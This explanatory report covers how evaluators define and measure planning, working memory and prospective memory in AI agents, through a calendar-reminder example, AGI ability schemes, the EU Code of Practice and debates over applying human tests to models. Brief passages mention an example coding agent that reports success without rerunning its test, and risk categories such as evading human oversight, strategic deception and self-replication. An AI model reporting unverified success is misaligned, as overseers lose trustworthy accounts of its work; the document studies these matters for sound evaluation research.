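# Defining and measuring planning and working memory in AI agents

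## What agent evaluations measure, and the terms they borrow from psychology

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and handle office work, and the strongest agents can work on a single job for hours or days. The people who test agents report whether the job got done, but also whether the agent can plan, hold information in mind and remember what it set out to do. Psychologists developed the terms for these abilities (planning, working memory and prospective memory), and tests of them, for humans. Before applying one of these terms to an agent, researchers have to turn it into a test and show that the test measures what the term means.

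### The parts of an agent

On its own, a language model reads text and continues it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The guide also describes the window as a "working memory" for the model, so the psychological term already appears in product documentation. Apart from the model's training, nothing outside the window affects what it writes. An instruction given on Monday can change what an agent does on Thursday only if the text the model reads on Thursday contains the instruction or something derived from it.

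The harness, the software around the model that many authors call a scaffold, supplies that text. The strictest definition, in de Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools; management of what enters and leaves the context window; and at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats the third condition as the harness's whole purpose, which is to give the model, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

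Tools are actions that the model can request but not carry out itself. To open a calendar, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness runs it and pastes the result into the context window.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called "chain of thought", before they answer or act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit this reasoning with especially large gains on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. It takes up room in the context window, and the harness doesn't have to keep it. Anthropic's guide, in a version from early 2026, describes an interface that keeps the reasoning during a series of tool calls and drops it when the user sends another message. A plan written only in that reasoning would then be lost. If a run becomes too long for the window, the harness can replace the older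 part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

The full record of one attempt, with every action, result and written step, is the trajectory.

### One missed reminder

Suppose that on Monday a manager asks an agent to reorganise the team's shared calendar so that nobody has two meetings at once, and to send everyone a reminder on Thursday to confirm their new times. The agent reads the calendar, finds eleven clashes, writes a short plan and starts moving meetings. People reply over the next two days, and each reply restarts the agent's loop. By Wednesday the exchange no longer fits in the context window, so the harness summarises it. On Thursday two people ask for changes, and the agent makes both but doesn't send the reminder. On Friday it reports that the calendar is in order.

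Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the standard parts of an evaluation that turn a run like this into a score. A task is an instruction with inputs and criteria for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the trial. The outcome is the final state of the calendar and the message log. It can differ from what the agent claims, so the score can depend on which of the two the grader checks. Here the grader might be a few lines of code that check for clashes and then look in the log for a message to every team member on Thursday. The first check passes and the second fails, so the trial scores zero, or half if the evaluator gives partial credit. A benchmark is a collection of tasks, and its main score is usually the share of them that the agent passes.

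The same agent may pass on one trial and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat the task and choose how to score the results. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The chance that it succeeds all three times (pass^3) is 0.75³, about 42%. Pass^3 is more relevant to someone who relies on the agent for a reminder every Thursday.

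Either number measures the model and the harness together, and the task and the grader affect it too. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Claude Opus 4.5, its November 2025 model, first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found vague tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

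Even if the calendar grader works correctly and the reminder did not go out, the score of zero has at least five possible explanations.

| Account | What happened in the run | A change that should rescue the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Poor plan | The agent's plan covered Monday to Wednesday and had no step for Thursday | Give the agent a correct plan on Monday |
| Lost information | Wednesday's summary left out the sentence about the reminder | Keep the original instruction in the context window |
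| Forgotten intention | The instruction and a sound plan were both in the window, but the agent handled the two replies and never acted on them | On Thursday morning, add a prompt to check what is due |
| Misread instruction | The agent took "a reminder on Thursday" to mean an entry in Thursday's calendar | Reword the instruction |
| Tool fault | The agent called the messaging tool, which reported success and delivered nothing | Repair the tool |

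The trajectory would show whether the agent called the messaging tool and what the summary left out. Telling a poor plan from a forgotten intention is harder, because an agent may never write its plan down. The reruns in the right-hand column help, but their results can be ambiguous. Giving the agent a correct plan on Monday also adds a second mention of the reminder to the context window. If the summary keeps that mention, the rerun could succeed because the agent remembered the reminder, not because it had a better plan.

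Developers care whether an agent fails at planning or at memory because the repairs differ, and a better summary does not help a model that plans badly. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, still treat task completion as the main measure of an agent, but they note the complaint that it gives little insight into failures, and they list planning and memory as separate capabilities to assess. Safety evaluators worry about agents that do these things well, because an agent that can keep to a plan for a week and act on an intention without a prompt can also carry a harmful project further before anybody notices. Regulators need evidence they can attach to a named risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires loss of control over AI to be assessed as a risk, and Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical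 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, accordingly sort the evidence by property, with separate verdicts on agency, strategic deception and six others. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST also presents better evaluation practice as a way to help organisations decide which AI systems to acquire and use.

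### What psychologists mean by the three abilities

**Planning.** Cognitive scientists typically view planning as reasoning about what to do, according to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026). A classic test is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The person has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need seven. The best first move depends on the moves that follow. With three discs, the smallest has to go straight to the third peg, because moving it to the middle peg first means the solution will take at least eight moves. Psychologists can count the moves a person makes beyond the minimum, and can also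 ask people to think aloud while they work.

A known weakness of the Tower of Hanoi score is that a person who has learned a trick can get a perfect score without looking ahead. The trick is to move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction, which leaves only one possible move on each turn in between.

**Working memory** is the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information for a current task. Remembering a phone number for ten seconds only requires holding information, but adding up its digits while keeping the number in mind also requires manipulating it.

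Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch gave the idea of working memory its best-known form in 1974. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes the puzzle they started from. Many psychologists assumed that the short-term store, which holds things like a phone number, was also the mind's general workspace, yet one patient had a severely reduced memory span and no obvious general trouble in thinking. Baddeley and Hitch imitated this condition in healthy adults by giving them irrelevant material to hold in short-term memory while they reasoned, understood prose or learned lists of words. For example, a participant might judge whether "A follows B" is true of the letters BA while keeping 5 8 1 9 4 2 ready to repeat. A load well below a person's span did little or no harm. A load that filled the span did moderate harm on all three kinds of task,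 but far less than one would expect if the short-term store were the whole workspace.

Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory involved more than a speech-based store, and proposed a "central executive" that directs attention and has limited capacity. It draws on the speech-based store, now called the phonological loop, and a second store for visual and spatial material. Critics objected that the executive was little more than a label for a small person inside the head. Hitch and colleagues concede that the early concept was open to this charge, and they still regard executive control as the main issue for future research.

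In Nelson Cowan's account, as summarised in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, working memory is the part of long-term memory that is currently active and needed for the task, together with a focus of attention that can take in only a small amount of it at once. This account does not require separate stores. The two accounts can therefore predict different experimental results. Doing two tasks together should impair performance if both draw on one limited pool of attention, but the impairment could be small if they draw mainly on different stores.

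George Miller's famous estimate was that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as unrelated digits. Cowan's is about four chunks, where a chunk is a meaningful group, so 911 007 101 123 counts as four. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects findings that make any single number doubtful. People recall around eight digits but close to six concrete words, and they hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. Human capacity therefore depends on the material, but it is tiny for all of these. By comparison, the "working memory" of Anthropic's models held 200,000 tokens as standard in early 2026.

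**Prospective memory** is remembering to carry out an intended action when a later time or event calls for it. In a talk that Meier (2019) discusses in *Toward an Ecological Approach to Prospective Memory*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser said, "We make a plan and have to remember to carry it out." *A Meta-Analysis and Critical Review of Prospective Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorder* gives two requirements for a test of prospective memory, which it takes from Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein. First, there must be a delay between forming the intention and acting on it, since otherwise the person can keep it in mind and the test is closer to one of vigilance. Second, the person must be doing another activity that is demanding enough that they have to break off from it to act.

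In Einstein and McDaniel's laboratory test of prospective memory, strings of letters appear on a screen, and the person presses a key to say whether each one is a real word. Beforehand, the experimenter also asks the person to press a different key when the word is an animal (the event-based version) or at a set time (the time-based version), and never repeats the request. People usually do worse with times than with events here, but *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* reports the opposite for a computerised set of household chores, so the ranking seems to depend on the task.

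The Thursday reminder appears to be time-based, but it looks more like an event-based task if the harness starts the agent on Thursday with a message that includes the date. *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* sets out another distinction psychologists make, between remembering *that* something is due and remembering *what* it is. An agent fails at the "what" if it stops on Thursday to search its notes for an outstanding task and finds none because the summary dropped it. If the agent can see the instruction but never stops to look for it, it has failed at the "that".

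### When a score counts as a measure of an ability

Planning, working memory and prospective memory are constructs: nobody can observe them directly, so researchers infer them from behaviour. To test for one, a researcher needs an operational definition, which states the procedure and the scoring rule. For prospective memory in the calendar agent it might be this: run the task 50 times, with at least two days of other work before Thursday, and count the share of runs in which the reminder reaches everybody that day. Another laboratory could follow this exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the resulting number as a measure of prospective memory, and precision alone does not supply it. A flaky messaging tool would lower the score. A harness with a built-in alarm clock would raise it. (What the terms should mean for an AI system in the first place is a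 further question.)

Uuk and colleagues encountered this problem when they reviewed tests of situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Two studies had positive results, but neither could rule out that the models had memorised the answers. The scores may have accurately counted correct answers, even if they didn't measure situational awareness.

Three kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. The first is convergent evidence, which is agreement between different tests of the same ability. Suppose a second test asks an agent that is editing a document to save a copy once the document passes 5,000 words. If both tests measure prospective memory, the agents that send the reminder most often should generally also save the copy most often. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tests look different, since results on two calendar tasks could agree merely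 because some models are good with calendars.

Discriminant evidence concerns whether tests of different abilities produce different patterns of scores, as they should. If the reminder test ranked twenty models in the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, an evaluator would have little reason to call it a memory test, since it might only be measuring overall ability. Better evidence that two tests measure different abilities would be one model that does well on the Tower of Hanoi and badly on the reminder test, and another that does the reverse.

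Evidence is predictive when a score forecasts other performance that people care about, such as how many follow-ups the agent misses in its first month in a real office. This overlaps with external validity, which is whether findings hold outside the test setting. AI safety research has a poor record on external validity. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, and none reached a high grade for it. Even a good forecast would not establish which ability the test measures. For example, the reminder test might predict missed follow-ups very well because both depend on the same unreliable messaging tool.

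## How planning and working memory are defined for AI agents

Researchers have three main ways to define "planning" and "working memory" so that they can test them in an AI agent. They can take the ability from a scheme of human abilities, write rules that a program can check the agent's behaviour against, or alter something during the agent's run and measure how its behaviour changes. The choice affects how they would evaluate an agent like the one that missed Thursday's reminder. Suppose that agent had instead kept the reminder in a notes file and acted on it. An evaluator using one published scheme would credit it with remembering, while one using another would probably have removed the file before the test.

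### Definitions taken from human abilities

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten "cognitive faculties" that they expect an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to need. By AGI they mean, roughly, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. Eight faculties are building blocks, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. They place planning under executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, and define it as the ability "to formulate sequences of future actions to achieve specific goals".

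The authors also class working memory as an executive function, because they think it draws on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They define it as the ability to "manipulate information internally in service of a goal", and give mental arithmetic as an example. They class prospective memory under memory, but an agent that forgets what it set out to do might also have a problem with "goal setting and maintenance", which is another executive function. A missed reminder could therefore count against either memory or executive functions, depending on the cause.

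Most psychologists define working memory as both holding and manipulating information, but Burnell and colleagues mention only manipulating it. In their scheme, repeating a phone number would presumably test memory, while adding up its digits would test executive functions.

One proposal is for evaluators to score a system by giving it many tests of each cognitive faculty, in varied formats, and keeping the questions private so that the system can't have trained on them. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tests under the same conditions. The system's score is the share of those people it beats. If 1,000 adults took the executive-function tests and an agent outscored 700 of them, it would be at the 70th percentile.

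The profile gives each faculty a single score, so planning and working memory would share a score with other abilities, such as suppressing a habitual response. An agent that planned very well but couldn't keep a list in order might get a middling score, and so might an agent with the opposite problem. To distinguish these agents, an evaluator would have to publish a separate score for each ability.

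The paper profiles three hypothetical systems but gives no scores for real ones. Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests and named executive functions among the five faculties with the largest gaps. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. They expect long tasks to be hard for a system that can't plan, but they don't present this as a finding.

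*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. Psychologists built this model by giving people large collections of tests and working out statistically which scores rise and fall together. The model has broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, and narrower ones beneath them, such as memory span. The paper derives ten abilities from the model, each worth up to 10 points, and counts a system that scores all 100 points as AGI.

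Working memory is one of the scheme's ten abilities, but planning is worth only one point within reasoning. To earn that point, a system must score at least 90% on two existing benchmarks: Natural Plan, which includes problems like fitting three European cities and a meeting with a friend into a 14-day trip, and Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. For deduction, the paper names the narrow human ability that the test resembles and sets the pass mark at the human level, 86% on a logic benchmark. It does neither for planning. The scheme draws on a century of human testing, but its planning point depends on benchmarks that AI researchers wrote for language models.

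The working-memory tests are closer to the human originals. Hendrycks and colleagues define working memory as the ability to "maintain, manipulate, and update information in active attention", so holding information counts as working memory. Two of the ten points are for text, and evaluators switch off external tools for both. For one, the model might read "Apple, 9, Truck, 3, Lamp, 6" and then have to say which number came after Truck. For the other, it might have to add 40 to the end of the list 10, 20, 30 and reverse the result. The remaining eight points are for sounds, images, video and combinations of these, including one point for answering questions about a film up to three hours long.

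GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored two out of ten, earning only the two text points. GPT-5, from 2025, scored four, including the planning point. Since a 2023 model could already get full marks on the text tests, they are too easy to distinguish between current agents. The total score isn't much help either, because an agent that only handles text could score two out of ten and still do its work just as well.

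The totals also depend on how the evaluator combines the parts. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their weights as one choice among many, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates their scores with other averages. GPT-5's visual processing score is 40 out of 100 with the original weights, but about 1 with a weighted geometric mean. That mean multiplies the parts together, and GPT-5 scored zero in visual reasoning and scanning. Its working-memory score would fall sharply for the same reason, since it scored zero for sound.

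Hendrycks and colleagues treat long-term memory storage as a separate ability. To test it, the evaluator has to start a new session, often after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, and again switch off external tools. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the context window as working memory, and they call it a "capability contortion" when a system relies on a very long window to make up for missing long-term storage. They say much the same about systems that search a database for facts. A notes file that carried the Thursday reminder would presumably be another workaround.

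Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. The criticism applies to the planning point, which has no human baseline. But Hendrycks and colleagues did produce scores, which others can at least check and dispute. Whether a scheme of human abilities is the right starting point for AI is a separate question.

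### What counts as "internal"

Burnell and colleagues say that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. For memory, they say that evaluators should look at how well a system keeps track of information, because short-term and long-term stores are mechanisms of the human brain and may not be relevant to AI. Their definition of working memory is hard to reconcile with this approach, because the word "internally" in it restricts where the work takes place.

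An agent that has to add up forty invoices could do all the arithmetic inside its neural network and produce the total in one go, write out a running total in its reasoning, save each subtotal in a notes file, or pass the whole list to a calculator. All four methods count equally under a definition that considers only the result, but a definition that requires the agent to manipulate the information internally excludes the calculator and may also exclude the notes file.

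Burnell and colleagues' definitions probably cover written reasoning. They include "thought generation" among their abilities, accept that thoughts can take the form of language, and cite reports on reasoning models as evidence that thoughts are useful to AI systems. They don't discuss whether a thought is still internal after the harness saves it to a file and later pastes it back.

Their position on tools makes the problem worse. They think evaluators should test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works, its parts may not be separable, and results for a bare model wouldn't represent what people use. They acknowledge that a model would then seem to become more intelligent whenever somebody improved its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also note that a tool can replace the ability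 under test. If an agent looks up a historical event on the internet, the test doesn't measure its memory for history. They recommend thinking through each test separately and, at the very least, giving the human participants the same tools.

Giving agents and humans the same tools can stop a test from measuring working memory. If the agent has a notes file and the humans have a notepad, the comparison is fair, but neither has to hold the digits in mind. An evaluator could instead read "internally" as a rule about test conditions, and allow the context window but no files or calculators. This would keep the framework neutral about what happens inside the model, but it would no longer test the whole system, at least for working memory. Either choice is defensible, but the same agent could get very different scores, so the evaluator has to say which one they made.

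### Definitions that start from the agent

An evaluator can also define planning and working memory without referring to human psychology. For planning, the evaluator specifies the starting situation, the permitted actions and the goal, and a program checks whether the agent's list of actions reaches the goal without breaking a rule. For memory, the program might track a warehouse's stock through hundreds of deliveries and compare the agent's answer with the correct count. These checks leave little doubt about whether the agent passed, but the reason it passed can still be disputed, because the program would also accept a Tower of Hanoi solution from an agent that only knew a rule for moving the smallest disc.

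Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, are more interested in how an agent uses its parts, and propose to find out by changing something in the run. They give each agent a profile of five numbers between 0 and 1, which an evaluator works out for each task and then averages:

- context sensitivity, which concerns the agent's control flow, meaning how it decides what to do next and when to stop
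- temporal continuity, which concerns memory
- multimodal coordination, which concerns tools
- adaptive interaction, which concerns planning
- metacognitive monitoring, which concerns whether the agent keeps a check on its own run and corrects it

They don't combine the five into a total, because two agents can solve the same number of tasks but fail the rest for different reasons. The method is to run a base task, repeat it with one controlled change, and compare the agent's behaviour. For memory and planning, they suggest the following.

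| | Memory (temporal continuity) | Planning (adaptive interaction) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Maintaining and updating a consistent picture of people, things and their states over a long interaction | Revising strategy in response to feedback within a session |
| Measures | Recall as the gap grows; consistency of commitments; noticing contradictions without a prompt; keeping track of several things at once | Improvement during the session; changing strategy after a failure; responding differently to different feedback |
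| Change to the run | Insert facts that contradict later inputs, lengthen the gap between a fact and its use, or extend the session beyond the context window | Put errors of syntax, capability or meaning into the results that tools return |
| Suggested score | Rates of consistency and recall as the gap grows | How often the agent follows a failed approach with a different one |

An evaluator could give the calendar agent the reminder instruction on Monday in some runs and on Wednesday in others, to see whether the shorter gap helps. To test planning, the evaluator could make the messaging tool fail on Thursday. The error would be a wrongly formatted address in some runs, which the agent can correct, and a lack of permission to send messages in others, which should make the agent look for another way to reach people.

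Planning here mostly means replanning. If an agent works out a perfect twenty-step plan and never meets an error, the test can't score its planning. An agent that never looks ahead but tries something different after every failure would do well on the suggested rate. Trying something different isn't always right either. If a messaging tool briefly loses its connection, the agent may only need to try again. Upreti and colleagues also propose checking whether the response suits the type of error, which would catch some of these cases.

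The memory measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "memory", but it covers much more than working memory. The paper compares working memory to the context window and lists it as one of several stores an agent might use. A low score wouldn't show which store was at fault, or whether the agent had failed to save a fact or to retrieve it.

Upreti and colleagues' example of a coding agent shows how the categories overlap. The agent tries to fix a failing test by changing a "less than" sign in the code. The test then fails in a different way, so the agent edits the file again and accidentally restores the original mistake. They count this as a memory failure, because the agent has lost track of its own edit, and also as a planning failure, because it treats the new error like the old one. The agent then reports success without rerunning the test, which they count against control flow and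 planning. They accept that one mistake can lower several scores and that finding the cause still requires reading the trajectory step by step.

Upreti and colleagues propose measuring agents with five numbers but report no experiment. Their profiles of typical agents are illustrations, and they leave the benchmark, the pass thresholds and the reliability checks to future work. They make a testable but still untested prediction that agents with the same success rate will have different profiles, and that the differences will predict which failures occur in real use.

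### A definition in full

None of these schemes gives enough detail for another laboratory to test whether an agent "keeps task information over a long run". One way to define this, using the calendar agent again, is as follows.

The evaluator starts each run by giving the agent six scheduling rules, such as "Priya has no meetings before 11". A program chooses the names, rooms and times at random, so the agent can't know the rules from its training. The evaluator then sends routine booking requests that don't involve the rules, because otherwise the agent could work out Priya's rule from her calendar without remembering it. The run ends with six test requests in random order, and the correct booking for each depends on a different rule.

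The context window holds 50,000 tokens, and each request uses about 1,000, including the agent's work on it. When the window fills up, the model writes a summary and the harness deletes the older text, including the opening message that contains the rules. The agent can therefore still see the rules after 10 requests, but after 100 it has only what it kept of them in its summaries.

The agent has the calendar and one notes file, which starts empty and which it can read or change at any time. It can't search its deleted messages, and the harness doesn't prompt it to check its notes. Calendar entries accept names and times but no free text, so that the agent can't store the rules there.

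**What varies.** The number of routine requests is 10, 100 or 400. The model, harness and test requests stay the same.

**Controls.** At each length, the evaluator runs the task 50 times in each of three conditions. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the scoring.

| Condition | What the agent is told | Correct test bookings after 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The rules, at the start only | 72% |
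| Restated | The rules at the start, and again just before the test requests | 92% |
| Withheld | No rules | 12% |

The restated condition measures how well the agent applies the rules when it doesn't have to remember them. Because it comes after the same 400 requests, it also controls for any general decline over a long run. The withheld condition measures how often the agent makes the right booking by luck or habit.

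**Scoring rule.** A program checks the final calendar. The retention score is the test result as a share of the possible range between the two controls:

retention = (test − withheld) / (restated − withheld)

With these numbers, the score is (72 − 12) / (92 − 12), or 75%. One bad summary could omit all six rules, so the evaluator should calculate uncertainty from the variation between whole runs. Treating 300 test bookings as 300 independent results would make the score look more precise than it is.

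A result counts against the claim that the agent retains at least 90% over 400 requests if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 90%. If the interval includes 90%, the evaluator needs more runs. If the agent gets fewer than 80% of the bookings right even with the rules restated, the test is void, because the agent applies the rules too poorly for the score to be good evidence about its memory. The evaluator has to set all of these limits before seeing any results.

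A high score would support a claim about this model with this harness and notes file. The evaluator could measure how much the file contributes by removing it and running everything again. A large drop in the score between 10 and 100 requests would suggest that the summary is losing the rules, though the evaluator would still need the restated condition to rule out a general decline.

The result wouldn't be a working-memory score in the psychologists' sense, because the agent only has to keep the rules and apply them, not rework them. Burnell and colleagues would probably classify it as memory, accept the notes file as part of the system, and give the human participants a notepad. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count it as neither working memory nor long-term storage, since the agent has a notes file and never starts a new session. It fits best under Upreti and colleagues' temporal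 continuity, where an evaluator varies, among other things, the gap between a fact and its use.

### Planning and memory in official texts

The European Union's rules mention planning but include no test for it. An appendix to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, lists fourteen capabilities that companies should treat as potential sources of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The seventh is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Operating autonomously and evading human oversight are listed separately. Memory is not on the list, and the glossary defines neither planning nor "long-horizon".

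The Code's appendix on model evaluations sets a general requirement that results be accurate within the test setting, externally valid and reproducible by other researchers. The glossary suggests ways to show accuracy, including large enough samples, controls for confounding variables and close inspection of trajectories. Companies also have to test the model with a harness and tools that match those they expect people to use with it, so the Code's approach is closer to testing the whole system than to testing the model without tools.

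These standards would rule out a careless planning test, but they don't specify a task, a length that counts as long-horizon, or a score that should cause concern. One company could report results on block-stacking puzzles, another could report the share of day-long software jobs its agent completes, and both could call their results evidence about long-horizon planning. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can also choose not to follow the Code and show in another way that it complies with the law, and enforcement by the European Commission starts on 2 August 2026.

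AI companies' safety policies tend to describe harms rather than the abilities behind them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives example thresholds concerning help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly groups its autonomy tasks into simplified AI research, simplified self-replication and "precursors", skills that come before a hazardous capability. An agent would presumably need planning and memory to copy itself from one computer to another, but an evaluator can test for self-replication without measuring either ability separately.

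## Arguments over applying human psychological constructs to AI

If a calendar agent misses three Thursday reminders in ten, an evaluator can report that rate. Saying that the agent has poor prospective memory is a bigger claim, because it implies that the agent would also forget other delayed tasks and invites readers to apply what they know about forgetful people. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human-like terms for language models are common and becoming more so. Among other assumptions, they question whether evaluators should use benchmarks originally meant for humans, though they accept that such assumptions are often useful.

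### Tests calibrated on people

Designers of psychological tests try out questions on a sample from some population, such as English-speaking adults, and keep those whose answers vary between people as their theory predicts. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a score has its usual meaning only within that population. A language model that takes the test will also get a score, but this doesn't show that the test measures the same thing in the model as in people.

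Memory tests such as repeating digits backwards are informative because people can hold only a few items in mind at a time, and some can hold more than others. A model that has all the digits in its context window may be nowhere near a limit. If it makes mistakes, they might have a cause with no human counterpart, such as the way its software splits digits into tokens.

Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing two groups on one test, called measurement invariance:

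P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

In words, test-takers with the same level of the ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A common way to check this is to model each answer as

answer = α + λ × ability + noise

and compare λ, the "loading", between the groups. The loading indicates how strongly the answer depends on the ability.

Sühr and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, answered a personality questionnaire. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, was designed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. They also had to discard 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers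 to them never varied.

This is evidence against using the questionnaire to measure GPT-4's personality, but it has little bearing on memory tests. Personality items call for self-description, whereas recalling a list of digits has a correct answer, and a model that gives it has at least done the task. The comparison is also odd because it sets differences between 470 people against differences between 100 runs of a single model. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. Researchers could compare many models instead, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has established what a representative sample would be. Thousands of models are available, and many derive from the same few.

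Before saying that a model with a digit span of seven has the working memory of an average adult, an evaluator would need to show that what makes the test harder for people, such as longer lists and distracting material, also makes it harder for models.

### Constructs that psychologists haven't settled

Psychologists don't agree on how to measure planning in humans, which weakens the case for borrowing their tests for AI. *Rethinking planning metrics* (Cunningham, Bavelier and Green, 2025) compared three commonly used tests. The Tower of London is similar to the Tower of Hanoi but uses coloured balls, the Zoo Map test asks for a route through a zoo that follows certain rules, and the Traveling Salesperson Problems ask for the shortest route through a set of points. The correlations between the tests were negligible, and they changed between the original sample and a replication. Cunningham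 and colleagues conclude that the tests very likely don't measure the same skill.

Cunningham, Bavelier and Green report in *Evaluating planning through play* that 67 undergraduates from this research also played four computer games that seemed to require planning. In Factory Balls, for example, the player dips a ball in several paints in the right order, covering parts of it along the way, to match a target pattern. The students played each game for 12 minutes, and their score was the highest level they completed. They also played Music Line, a control game that needs fast reactions but no planning.

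| Correlation with | Factory Balls | Grabbot | Human Resource Machine | Robot.Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbot | 0.31 | | | |
| Human Resource Machine | 0.28 | 0.15 | | |
| Robot.Start | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.42 | |
| Music Line (control) | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Tower of London | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Zoo Map | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Traveling Salesperson | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
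| Paper folding (spatial reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Backwards block-tapping (working memory) | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

With this sample size, Cunningham and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.17 as evidence of no relationship, one above 0.31 as evidence of a relationship, and anything in between as undecided. The games did better than the standard tests, but only one pair, Human Resource Machine and Robot.Start, was above 0.31. Both of those games also correlated with the control game, so the students who did well at them may just have been quick. Cunningham and colleagues prefer Factory Balls and Grabbot, which have a correlation of 0.31 and so share about 10% of their variation. Factory Balls correlated more strongly with paper folding than with any of the other planning games.

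They reply that planning draws on more basic skills, so a good test of planning should overlap with tests of those skills. That's reasonable, but it makes the claim that a game measures planning harder to refute, because a correlation between game scores and spatial reasoning could count for or against the claim.

Other evidence gives more support to the idea that planning is a single ability. *The Cognitive Components of Complex Planning*, an online experiment with 476 people and nine tasks, found moderate correlations across most measures. Scores in Four-in-a-Row, a two-player game, correlated with scores in every other task, including two simpler planning tasks. However, the statistical analysis pointed to distinct factors for planning in different kinds of problem. Unreliable tests can also make the measured correlation between two abilities lower than the true one. If the true correlation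 is 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.3.

Psychologists disagree about what even a single test measures. According to *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*, some researchers think the Tower of London measures high-level cognitive control, while others think it measures lower-level procedural planning or the demands on working memory.

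One reason these disputes are hard to settle is the "task impurity" problem. Executive functions need something to operate on, so any test of them also measures how well people deal with that material. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* gives the example of the spatial n-back, in which people judge whether a position matches the one n steps earlier. A low score could come from a general problem with executive functions, a specific problem with updating memory, or trouble with spatial processing. (Researchers also dispute what the n-back measures in language models.)

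Tests of inhibition, the ability to suppress a habitual response, can correlate weakly with each other. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and in the flanker task, they respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* lists 12 publications in which the correlation between the two tasks ranges from −0.05 to 0.23. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* left between 77% and 95% of the variation in inhibition scores unexplained. It considers two possible explanations, task impurity and the absence of any single ability to inhibit. In favour of the second, it notes that tests of updating working memory also correlate weakly, yet other studies found a common factor behind them. Working memory therefore seems better supported as a single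 ability than inhibition.

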